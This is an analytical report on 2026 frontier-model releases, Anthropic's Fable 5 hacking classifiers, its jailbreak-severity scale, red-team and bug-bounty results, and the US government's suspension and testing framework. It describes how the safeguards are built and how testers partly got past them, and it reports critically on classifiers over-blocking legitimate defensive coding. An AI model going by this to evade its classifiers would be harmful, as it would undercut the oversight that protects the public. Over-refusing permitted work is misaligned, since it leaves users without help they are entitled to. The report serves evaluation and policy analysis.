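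In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws and calls the lack of detail "a big problem". After five months, the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings and could not reconcile its lists with the claim of 421 fixes. For example, one list had 70 flaws with standard public identifiers and another had 82. VulnCheck suspects the ledger was poorly reviewed, but still considers such AI tools extremely valuable for finding flaws. The ledger is much of the evidence available to outsiders without access to the model.

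AISI's tests partly fill this gap. They support Anthropic's claims about exploits and multi-step attacks, but they cannot establish how many flaws the model found or whether an older model would have found them too. Independent researchers could have investigated both questions if the restriction had not denied them ordinary access.

Anthropic's only condition for ending the restriction was that it first develop much stronger safeguards. It never set a date or a test score. On 2 June it said that it had not developed such safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public.

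## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: a general release that depends on jailbreak testing

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. It offered Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing and released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 runs with extra safeguards that block much work in hacking, biology and chemistry.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 was at least as good at hacking in the company's own tests, but its safeguards allowed Anthropic to release it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. It focused on making the classifiers hard to evade and left most of the work on false alarms until later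 so that it could release the model sooner.

### Why the decision rests on the safeguards

When the classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Customers who reach the model through their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted in to the same switch to Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 helps an attacker no more than Opus 4.8, which was already public, if the classifiers catch every dangerous hacking request. But an attacker who gets past all the safeguards can use Mythos 5. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 built a working exploit in 8.8% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Capability tests can measure that tenfold difference but not how likely an attacker is to get past the safeguards, so Anthropic also needed to test how well the safeguards withstand attack.

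Anthropic did not report separate hacking scores for Fable 5. The classifiers flagged all but three of 410 ExploitBench runs, after an average of 27 turns, so the company treated Fable 5's hacking ability as equal to that of Opus 4.8. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those runs, so the results are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would stop a determined attacker.

As with Mythos Preview, no fixed threshold required Anthropic to add these protections. Besides its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company has a compliance framework with two levels for hacking. It placed Mythos 5 in the lower level, which covers models that still depend on people to carry out large attacks. Anthropic added the classifiers because of the test scores.

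The classifiers also offer no protection if someone steals the weights, because they run on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biology abilities without the safeguards, for example by theft. The system card's robustness section covers only the hacking safeguards. The card has no comparable section for the new biology classifiers, although the public release depends on them too.

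### What the classifiers block

The hacking safeguard works in two stages. A small program called a probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. Because the probe needs little compute, Anthropic can run it on everything and keep the more compute-intensive check for a small share of requests. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work on building frontier AI systems.

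Anthropic divides hacking work, much of which serves both defenders and attackers, into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, authorised break-in tests | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow in principle, but block a large share |
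| Benign use | Debugging, applying patches, analysing logs | Allow |

The third row reflects what Anthropic calls a "safety margin". The company sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request must look clearly safe to get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin catches more disguised requests, and a user who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches harmless material first.

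Switching flagged requests to a weaker model makes a wide margin easier to accept. A programmer whose request triggers a false alarm in the app still gets an answer from a capable model, which disrupts his work less than a refusal would. The benefit is smaller for customers who haven't opted in to the switch, and for work that Opus 4.8 also declines.

### Grading a jailbreak

No safeguard of this kind stops everything, so developers need a way to tell trivial failures from dangerous ones. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak: minor ones, which reach only into the safety margin; narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour; and universal ones. After the launch, it began drafting a more detailed scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

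Anthropic rates a jailbreak on four measures:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn of the technique.

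The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic may raise the level when it thinks the score understates the danger, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would get level 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

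This is sensible for deciding what to fix first. But it also means a jailbreak is rated less serious whenever another company releases a comparable model with weaker protections. The rules that let a developer relax its safeguards in response to a rival's share this weakness.

Anthropic later stated that nobody had found a critical jailbreak. On this scale, that is a weaker claim than saying nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In Anthropic's example, a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to turn into an attack, easy to discover and effective on a highly capable model. A universal jailbreak known only to a trusted tester would score zero on discoverability and might rank lower, although Anthropic could use its discretion to raise the level.

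### The tests of Fable 5

Anthropic built a set of hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. If testers failed to get Fable 5 to complete one, it was probably because the safeguards had held rather than because the task was too hard. Since the Opus models could usually do these tasks, a success shows a gap in the safeguards but doesn't show that an attacker could reach the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

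| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Two efforts of about five days each | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
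| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | None |
| ALICE | Not stated | None of the set tasks completed |
| AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

The automated attacker is a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training, which Anthropic used to try to get help from other models. It has a fixed budget, so results are comparable across models. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its usual safeguards, so 5% for Fable 5 is a large improvement. According to SC Media's launch coverage, Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real hacking, but said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex ones.

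Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each weakness they find, draw on a much wider range of people. The public bounty produced about one task-specific jailbreak per 500 hours of effort. But its participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, not Fable 5, and the outside firms mostly did the same. Participants also had no direct programming access, so they could not automate their attacks heavily, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, though Anthropic's own attacker could. The bounty results therefore probably overstate how hard jailbreaking would be for a well-equipped attacker.

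AISI's results are the least reassuring and probably the most informative. Its testers had the final launch version of the safeguards. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, though not to complete long tasks reliably. AISI was still working on this when Anthropic released the model, and thought further changes might succeed.

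Another outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none got the model to help. The contrast with AISI's result suggests that a model can resist known jailbreaks and still fail within hours against specialists who design a new one.

Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to hold for several days against top experts. They roughly did for complete attacks, but not for single answers. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the company plans to update its defences quickly, so the case for release depends partly on how fast it can fix them after launch. This approach is reasonable when the developer controls the servers, but no test before launch can fully check it.

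### Fable 5.1

In September, Anthropic reran the automated attack with changed tasks, a newer grader and eight runs per model. These changes meant the June figure of 5% was no longer comparable, so Anthropic also retested Fable 5. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in 74 hours of testing, but it did find 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the records and judged that its policy permits every individual request. One candidate was a case of finding and repairing a flaw, and six others led to no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers got an exploit only after a second, less capable model supplied the critical parts.

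Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1. This is plausible, but the company gives no comparison run, so it remains unclear how much Fable 5.1 contributed to the four exploits, which is what the measure of capability gain is supposed to capture. The case also shows how much a jailbreak count depends on the developer's policy, because a tester may get a harmful result that the policy doesn't count as a jailbreak.

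The other outside tests found less. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. The security firm Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 24 programs with known flaws. Fable 5.1 identified flaws, which its policy allows, but built no working exploit. Gray Swan also tried to extract information with 100 harmful questions and 100 that had both harmful and legitimate uses. It got useful answers to none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones.

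Anthropic had found no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5 by then, but it described its safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible" to break.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI measures the robustness of both the model alone and the full system. To test the model alone, it switches off the production safeguards and sends the model a fixed set of attacks written by other AI models. On the hacking set, Astra refused 91.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% of the time (53.9% to 64.1%), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

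The choice of attacks can explain part of the gain. OpenAI instructed the attacking models to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. The effect is clearest in biology, where Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. Sol does not fail this often in ordinary use. A new set of attacks aimed at Astra would presumably lower its score too. To limit the problem, OpenAI took half the prompts in each set from an attacker that it had not used in training Astra. The gain is therefore probably real, but its size is a better measure of how Astra handles these particular attacks than of how it will handle future ones.

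These figures also cannot be used to rank Astra against Fable 5. OpenAI's 91.5% measures refusals by a model tested without its classifiers, whereas Anthropic's automated attacker faced both the model and its classifiers.

OpenAI also tests Astra against attackers that adapt to its answers over several turns. OpenAI scores the worst case, so a model passes only if it resists every attempt. If a model resists each of *n* independent attempts with probability *p*, its chance of passing is *pⁿ*.

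| Resistance to one attempt | Passes 10 attempts | Passes 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 59.0% | 0.5% | Almost never |
| 91.5% | 41% | 1.2% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A refusal rate of 91.5% would therefore offer little protection by itself against someone who can try 50 times. To have a 90% chance of refusing all of 100 attempts, a model would have to fail no more than about once in 950 attempts.

Real attempts are seldom independent, and this can make the average misleading in the other direction. Suppose a model always resists nine out of ten harmful requests and resists the tenth half the time. Its average resistance is 95%, and the formula predicts that it would resist all ten attempts on about 60% of requests. In fact it would do so on the nine requests it always resists, or 90%, and almost certainly fail at least once on the tenth. Worst-case scoring reveals this kind of concentrated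 weakness, which an attacker who can choose the request will look for. Astra also did better than OpenAI's earlier models on this measure.

For the full system, OpenAI also runs regression tests, which check that jailbreaks found in the past no longer work. None of the previously reported hacking jailbreaks, or systematic variations on them, led to a qualifying exploit. The search for new methods found more jailbreaks that got the system to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Passing a regression test is a minimum requirement, because the developer has already had the chance to block every attack in it.

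One part of the automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time, or about 23 years on a single chip. That estimate excludes the computing power used by the attacking models. OpenAI also gave its internal attackers access to Astra's private reasoning and to the safeguards' internal rules, which outsiders lack. The four outside firms that found no qualifying jailbreak were told which layer had blocked each attempt. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get past the policy and leave enough of the model's ability intact. These advantages make a failed search more convincing, because real attackers would have less information.

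### What a failed search proves

None of the 2,000 submissions to the private bounty succeeded. If each had been an independent trial, this result would be compatible at the 95% level with a success rate of up to about 0.15%. At that rate, another 2,000 submissions would have a 95% chance of producing at least one jailbreak. The result therefore rules out easy success, but another effort of the same size could still succeed.

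Even this calculation is generous, because attackers learn from their failures and differ greatly in skill. Counting attempts gives an amateur's guess the same weight as a specialist's third day of work. A better measure is how long the best available people need to succeed, which AISI reports.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. The effort required to find them had risen sharply in some cases. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse grew about fortyfold. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, gives the times as 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one.

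Seven hours is a real obstacle to a curious amateur but a small one to a group prepared to spend months on an attack. A group that finds a universal jailbreak can also reuse it or pass it on, so the time to discovery measures only the effort behind the first success, and later users may need almost none. This is a good reason for Anthropic to include discoverability in its scale and for both companies to monitor accounts after launch.

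The improvement is also uneven. Davies reports that biological misuse took about 5 hours to unlock, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others took about 5 hours. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Performance on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance. Greater capability alone thus does little to make models safer, and the gains come from companies' work on specific kinds of request.

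AISI warns against extending its series from 10 minutes and 7 hours to the days it spent on Fable 5. It had to adapt its methods to long hacking tasks, worked in a short testing window and reported only interim results, so its time on Fable 5 does not measure the safeguards' relative strength. The earlier figures also concern biology rather than hacking.

A failed search therefore shows only what particular testers could not find with the time and access they had. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours amount to less than two working weeks for one person. Together, the tests indicate that an unskilled user would be unlikely to get extensive hacking help from Fable 5. They are much weaker evidence that a patient, expert team would fail, and that kind of attacker would benefit most from Mythos 5's extra ability.

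### Jailbreaks reported after release

Reports of jailbreaks followed within days of the launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have bypassed the safeguards with prompts. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic then suspended both models until the end of the month.

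Anthropic tested other models to check what the jailbreak had added. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On this evidence the jailbreak added almost no capability, and Anthropic classed it as minor. Because Anthropic ran the other models, this comparison is much stronger support than the expectation it offered in the Trajectory Labs case.

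But the episode also shows the limits of the earlier searches. Researchers got past a boundary that Anthropic meant to enforce, and the company had to train a new classifier in response. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but that figure does not measure how well it would block other techniques. Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. As of 30 June, the company knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

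*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, provides a broader outside check of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The models resisted most attacks, but some succeeded. The requests span ten categories of harm, many of them outside the areas Fable's special classifiers cover, so the successes do not by themselves show that those classifiers failed.

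### False positives

Users noticed immediately how strict the safeguards were. Anthropic said at the launch that the classifiers would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, but the interruptions fall mostly on people who work close to the blocked subjects, including the defenders Anthropic most wants to help.

The Context (2026) sided with the researchers who complained that Fable 5 blocked harmless work. It accepted that starting strictly and relaxing later was right for such a capable model, but argued that the classifiers reacted to keywords instead of judging intent, and so burdened honest users more than real attackers. The tests only partly support this view. 10a Labs found that the classifiers recognised the broader pattern of an attack as well as risky words, but a classifier that does this can still overreact to an innocent sentence.

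There was also confusion about whether Fable 5 told users when a weaker model had taken over. Anthropic at first made its safeguards against frontier AI development invisible to users. Two days after launch, it changed them to switch to an Opus model, as the other safeguards did.

In response to the wider complaint, Anthropic said it had expected the false alarms to be frustrating but had accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone. The new classifier, introduced as a fix after the Amazon report, temporarily increased false alarms on routine coding and debugging.

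OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol. It let users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. OpenAI estimated that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but this figure does not measure the harm prevented, because "potentially harmful" activity includes legitimate work. OpenAI's biology tests show the same tradeoff that SecureBio found in Astra. Unsafe answers to the most severe requests fell from 5.7% with Sol to 0.2%, while wrongful refusals of benign requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

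Anthropic relaxed some of its restrictions with Fable 5.1. As with Opus 5, it let all users search source code for flaws, but not compiled programs. It also reduced the blocking of purely defensive work, such as secure coding and repairing known flaws. In Anthropic's sample of real traffic, Fable 5.1 blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5 had at launch. It still blocked more than Opus 5 because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

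## Government testing and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic itself judged that its safeguards were strong enough for a public launch. Three days later, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted who could use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The government had no statute on AI releases when it interrupted the launch, and it did not publish a test result.

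### What the order required

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from the two models, including those on Anthropic's staff. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order legally required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic suspended access for all users, which the order did not require, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

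Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs an export licence. As legal grounds, Commerce cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might end up with foreign military intelligence.

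Both commentaries doubt that these rules cover such a broad order. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to Canadians as well as Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls the order's worldwide scope unprecedented.

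A more basic question is whether using a model involves an export at all. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau advised that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the bureau authority over remote access, which implies that the bill's sponsors think it lacks that authority now.

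The government's best reply is probably that a rival with access to the model could distill it by training a copy on its answers, which might amount to a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to compiled software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, but the regulations do not treat giving the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

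Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). A clause in its section on model releases states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Commerce avoided a direct conflict by relying on export law instead, but in practice Anthropic still faced a licence requirement.

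### Whether test results played a part

The letter's contents and dates are on record, but the reasons for it are much less clear. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later traced the concern to the report by Amazon's researchers and found that weaker models could do the same work.

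Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, gives a more alarming account in which the bypass unlocked unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing exploits. Anthropic's account is better supported because the company named the models it compared and published what they could do. But Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, and outsiders cannot compare its results with the government's.

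In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, answered questions from a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, makes such assessments. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter, because letters of this kind do not require such a review.

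Kessler's account is possible, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's. Anthropic says that the US government helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that CAISI's researchers later judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If both accounts are right, the government may have worried more about the consequences of a safeguard failure than about its likelihood. A published evaluation of Fable 5 would settle the question, but NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, does not list one on its website.

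The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had produced a more worrying result than Amazon's. In its launch post of 9 June, Anthropic acknowledged that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing window. The notice of 12 June stated only that no tester had found one. Both statements were true, but someone who read only the notice would not have learned of AISI's progress.

### How access returned

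*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. After the order, the two sides negotiated.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies could then use it. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government trusted its users. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 took longer to reach partners abroad, and on 9 July only a narrow set of American organisations had it (Quartz,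 2026).

The known technical change was the new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. It probably did little to reduce the danger, since the technique had given attackers almost no help. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but that is not a standard other developers could test their models against.

Anthropic also made promises that may matter more. It promised to give the government expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff on hand. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government testing.

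### The release of GPT-5.6 Sol

The government also affected OpenAI's next release, though without a formal order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, announced that the company was limiting the model to a small group of trusted partners, roughly 20 according to Quartz, at the government's request. OpenAI had judged Sol to be below its Critical level for hacking, so its own framework would have allowed a wider launch with safeguards.

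A source told Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. The request may therefore not have been a consequence of the Fable order, although it came two weeks later. The order may have made OpenAI more willing to agree, but that is an inference.

OpenAI's executives could not explain how the White House chose the customers. They said the company sent a list and got feedback on it, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Meanwhile, CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The administration then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

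The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would from then on need explicit government approval for their lists of partners. An official disputed this, saying that companies take part voluntarily and that the administration gives no such approvals. That may be legally right, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its best product for two and a half weeks, which gave it good reason not to risk refusing.

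### Who tests for governments

The two government testers have no power of their own to stop a release.

| | CAISI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI | Early access that developers agree to give |
| Is taking part voluntary? | Yes | Yes |
| What it publishes | Mostly evaluations of Chinese models, and guidance on testing | Evaluations of named models, including American ones, and reports on trends |
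| Power to stop a release | None, but its parent department has used export controls | None |

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Lutnick re-established under its present name in June 2025. It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated the two earlier ones. The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions notes that the centre gets real access to models before and after release but has no statutory authority to delay or block them, or even to disclose its findings.

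CAISI's freedom to publish has been uncertain too. In June, Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter of 30 June in which he raised the reported order with the White House. The halt was incomplete or temporary, because NIST lists later assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. In July, CAISI and the UK institute also jointly reported that the safeguards of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The public mostly learns of CAISI's work on American models through the developers, as it did with Fable 5, and developers have an interest in quoting the favourable parts.

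The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) writes that one director left in April after four days and his successor resigned in July after three months. NIST's director then filled in. Khanna also objects that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

AISI publishes more about American models but depends on foreign companies for access, which it nearly lost in September. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". The Reuters report *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) gives the more practical reason that the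 administration wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners.

Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already kept one model from the institute that month. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1 after the White House's request. This is hard to verify because Anthropic published the model's system card in early September, but the request became public only on about the 25th.

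The administration reversed itself within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that American developers could again give AISI early access. If the request had stood, the US government would also have lost the kind of evidence AISI produced on Fable 5.

### How time limits the tests

Even testers who have the developer's full cooperation have to work to its launch date. AISI states in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra that limited testing time reduced the depth of its analysis and that it did not complete some planned tests. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, while Apollo Research had three days with Astra. Both periods are short, because a single attack on a simulated network can involve work that would take a specialist 20 hours, and testers need to repeat it many times.

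A simple model gives a sense of what the days are worth. Suppose that a team would need *T* working days on average to find a certain weakness, and that its chance of success is the same each day. Its chance of finding the weakness within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). For a weakness that takes 20 days on average:

| Testing time | Chance of finding the weakness |
|---|---|
| 3 working days | 14% |
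| 10 working days | 39% |
| 30 calendar days (about 21 working days) | 65% |

These figures are only illustrative, because real teams learn as they go and several can work at once. But they show why finding no jailbreak in three days is weak evidence that none exists. Short tests by very skilled people are still worth running, because they can find jailbreaks that work, as AISI did within hours with Fable 5.

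Outsiders also have much less computing power than developers. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to about 80 years on one chip. Anthropic has promised government testers computing power, which addresses this gap. Testers also need the right version of the model, as AISI's first evaluation of Mythos Preview showed.

Under the June executive order, developers can offer the government up to 30 days with a model before it goes to other trusted partners. Gizmodo reports that an earlier draft called for 90 days. Ninety days would have given testers time for laboratory studies or repeated attacks, but it is longer than the interval between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2.

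### The voluntary framework, June to December 2026

Trump's executive order gave officials 60 days to design the framework. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified set of hacking tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access and help it choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The order sets no threshold for biology, although Quartz names Sol's biology skills among the reasons for federal scrutiny.

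A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration then decided to share the text only with selected companies, Forlini (2026) reported on 4 August. According to Fortune (2026), the public did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be.

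CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still not public on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration nevertheless declined to hand over key documents.

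CAISI has been more open about methods. NIST, whose latest notices abbreviate the centre's name as CAISSI, is inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift. Companies may therefore soon have a public account of how to run such tests, but still not of what result would lead the government to delay a model. As of December 2026, federal review is still officially voluntary, while state laws and the EU's rules impose separate duties.

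### The dispute over government control

The best argument for a government check is that without one, developers write the thresholds, run most of the tests and profit from the release. A public tester has no product to sell, and intelligence agencies know things about foreign attackers that a company does not. Early access also lets the government fix its own systems first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted part of this argument when he told CNBC that a company seeking to release a powerful model widely needs to be confident in its safety claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions, and that standard applies to governments as much as to developers.

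Anthropic does not oppose the power to block a release, but it wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. It objects to the June order because it considers a narrow jailbreak an unworkable standard. Every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, it argues, so applying the standard evenly would halt almost all releases. This argument is persuasive, and a government that wants to act on jailbreaks needs some measure of how much harm each one makes possible.

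Industry usually objects to delay. OpenAI complains that restricted access keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that departing from a pro-innovation strategy would put the US at risk in the AI race. The delays so far have been short, at 13 days for Sol and about 19 for Fable 5. But an unpredictable delay can do more harm than its length suggests, because customers cannot plan around it.

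The framework applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). This scope is harder to defend on safety grounds, because review before release is most valuable for open-weight models. A developer can withdraw a closed model or patch its safeguards within hours, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

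Officials could also use their power arbitrarily. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler told the same hearing that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path. Companies that hear this can hardly regard participation as voluntary. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), smaller firms that officials have not briefed may stay out because they know too little about the framework.

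The administration also has other interests in these companies. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Altman has confirmed talks about a possible government stake in OpenAI. This makes unexplained decisions harder to trust, though it doesn't prove an improper motive in June. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites the administration's openness to outside interests and its cuts to agencies as reasons to doubt its capacity for oversight.

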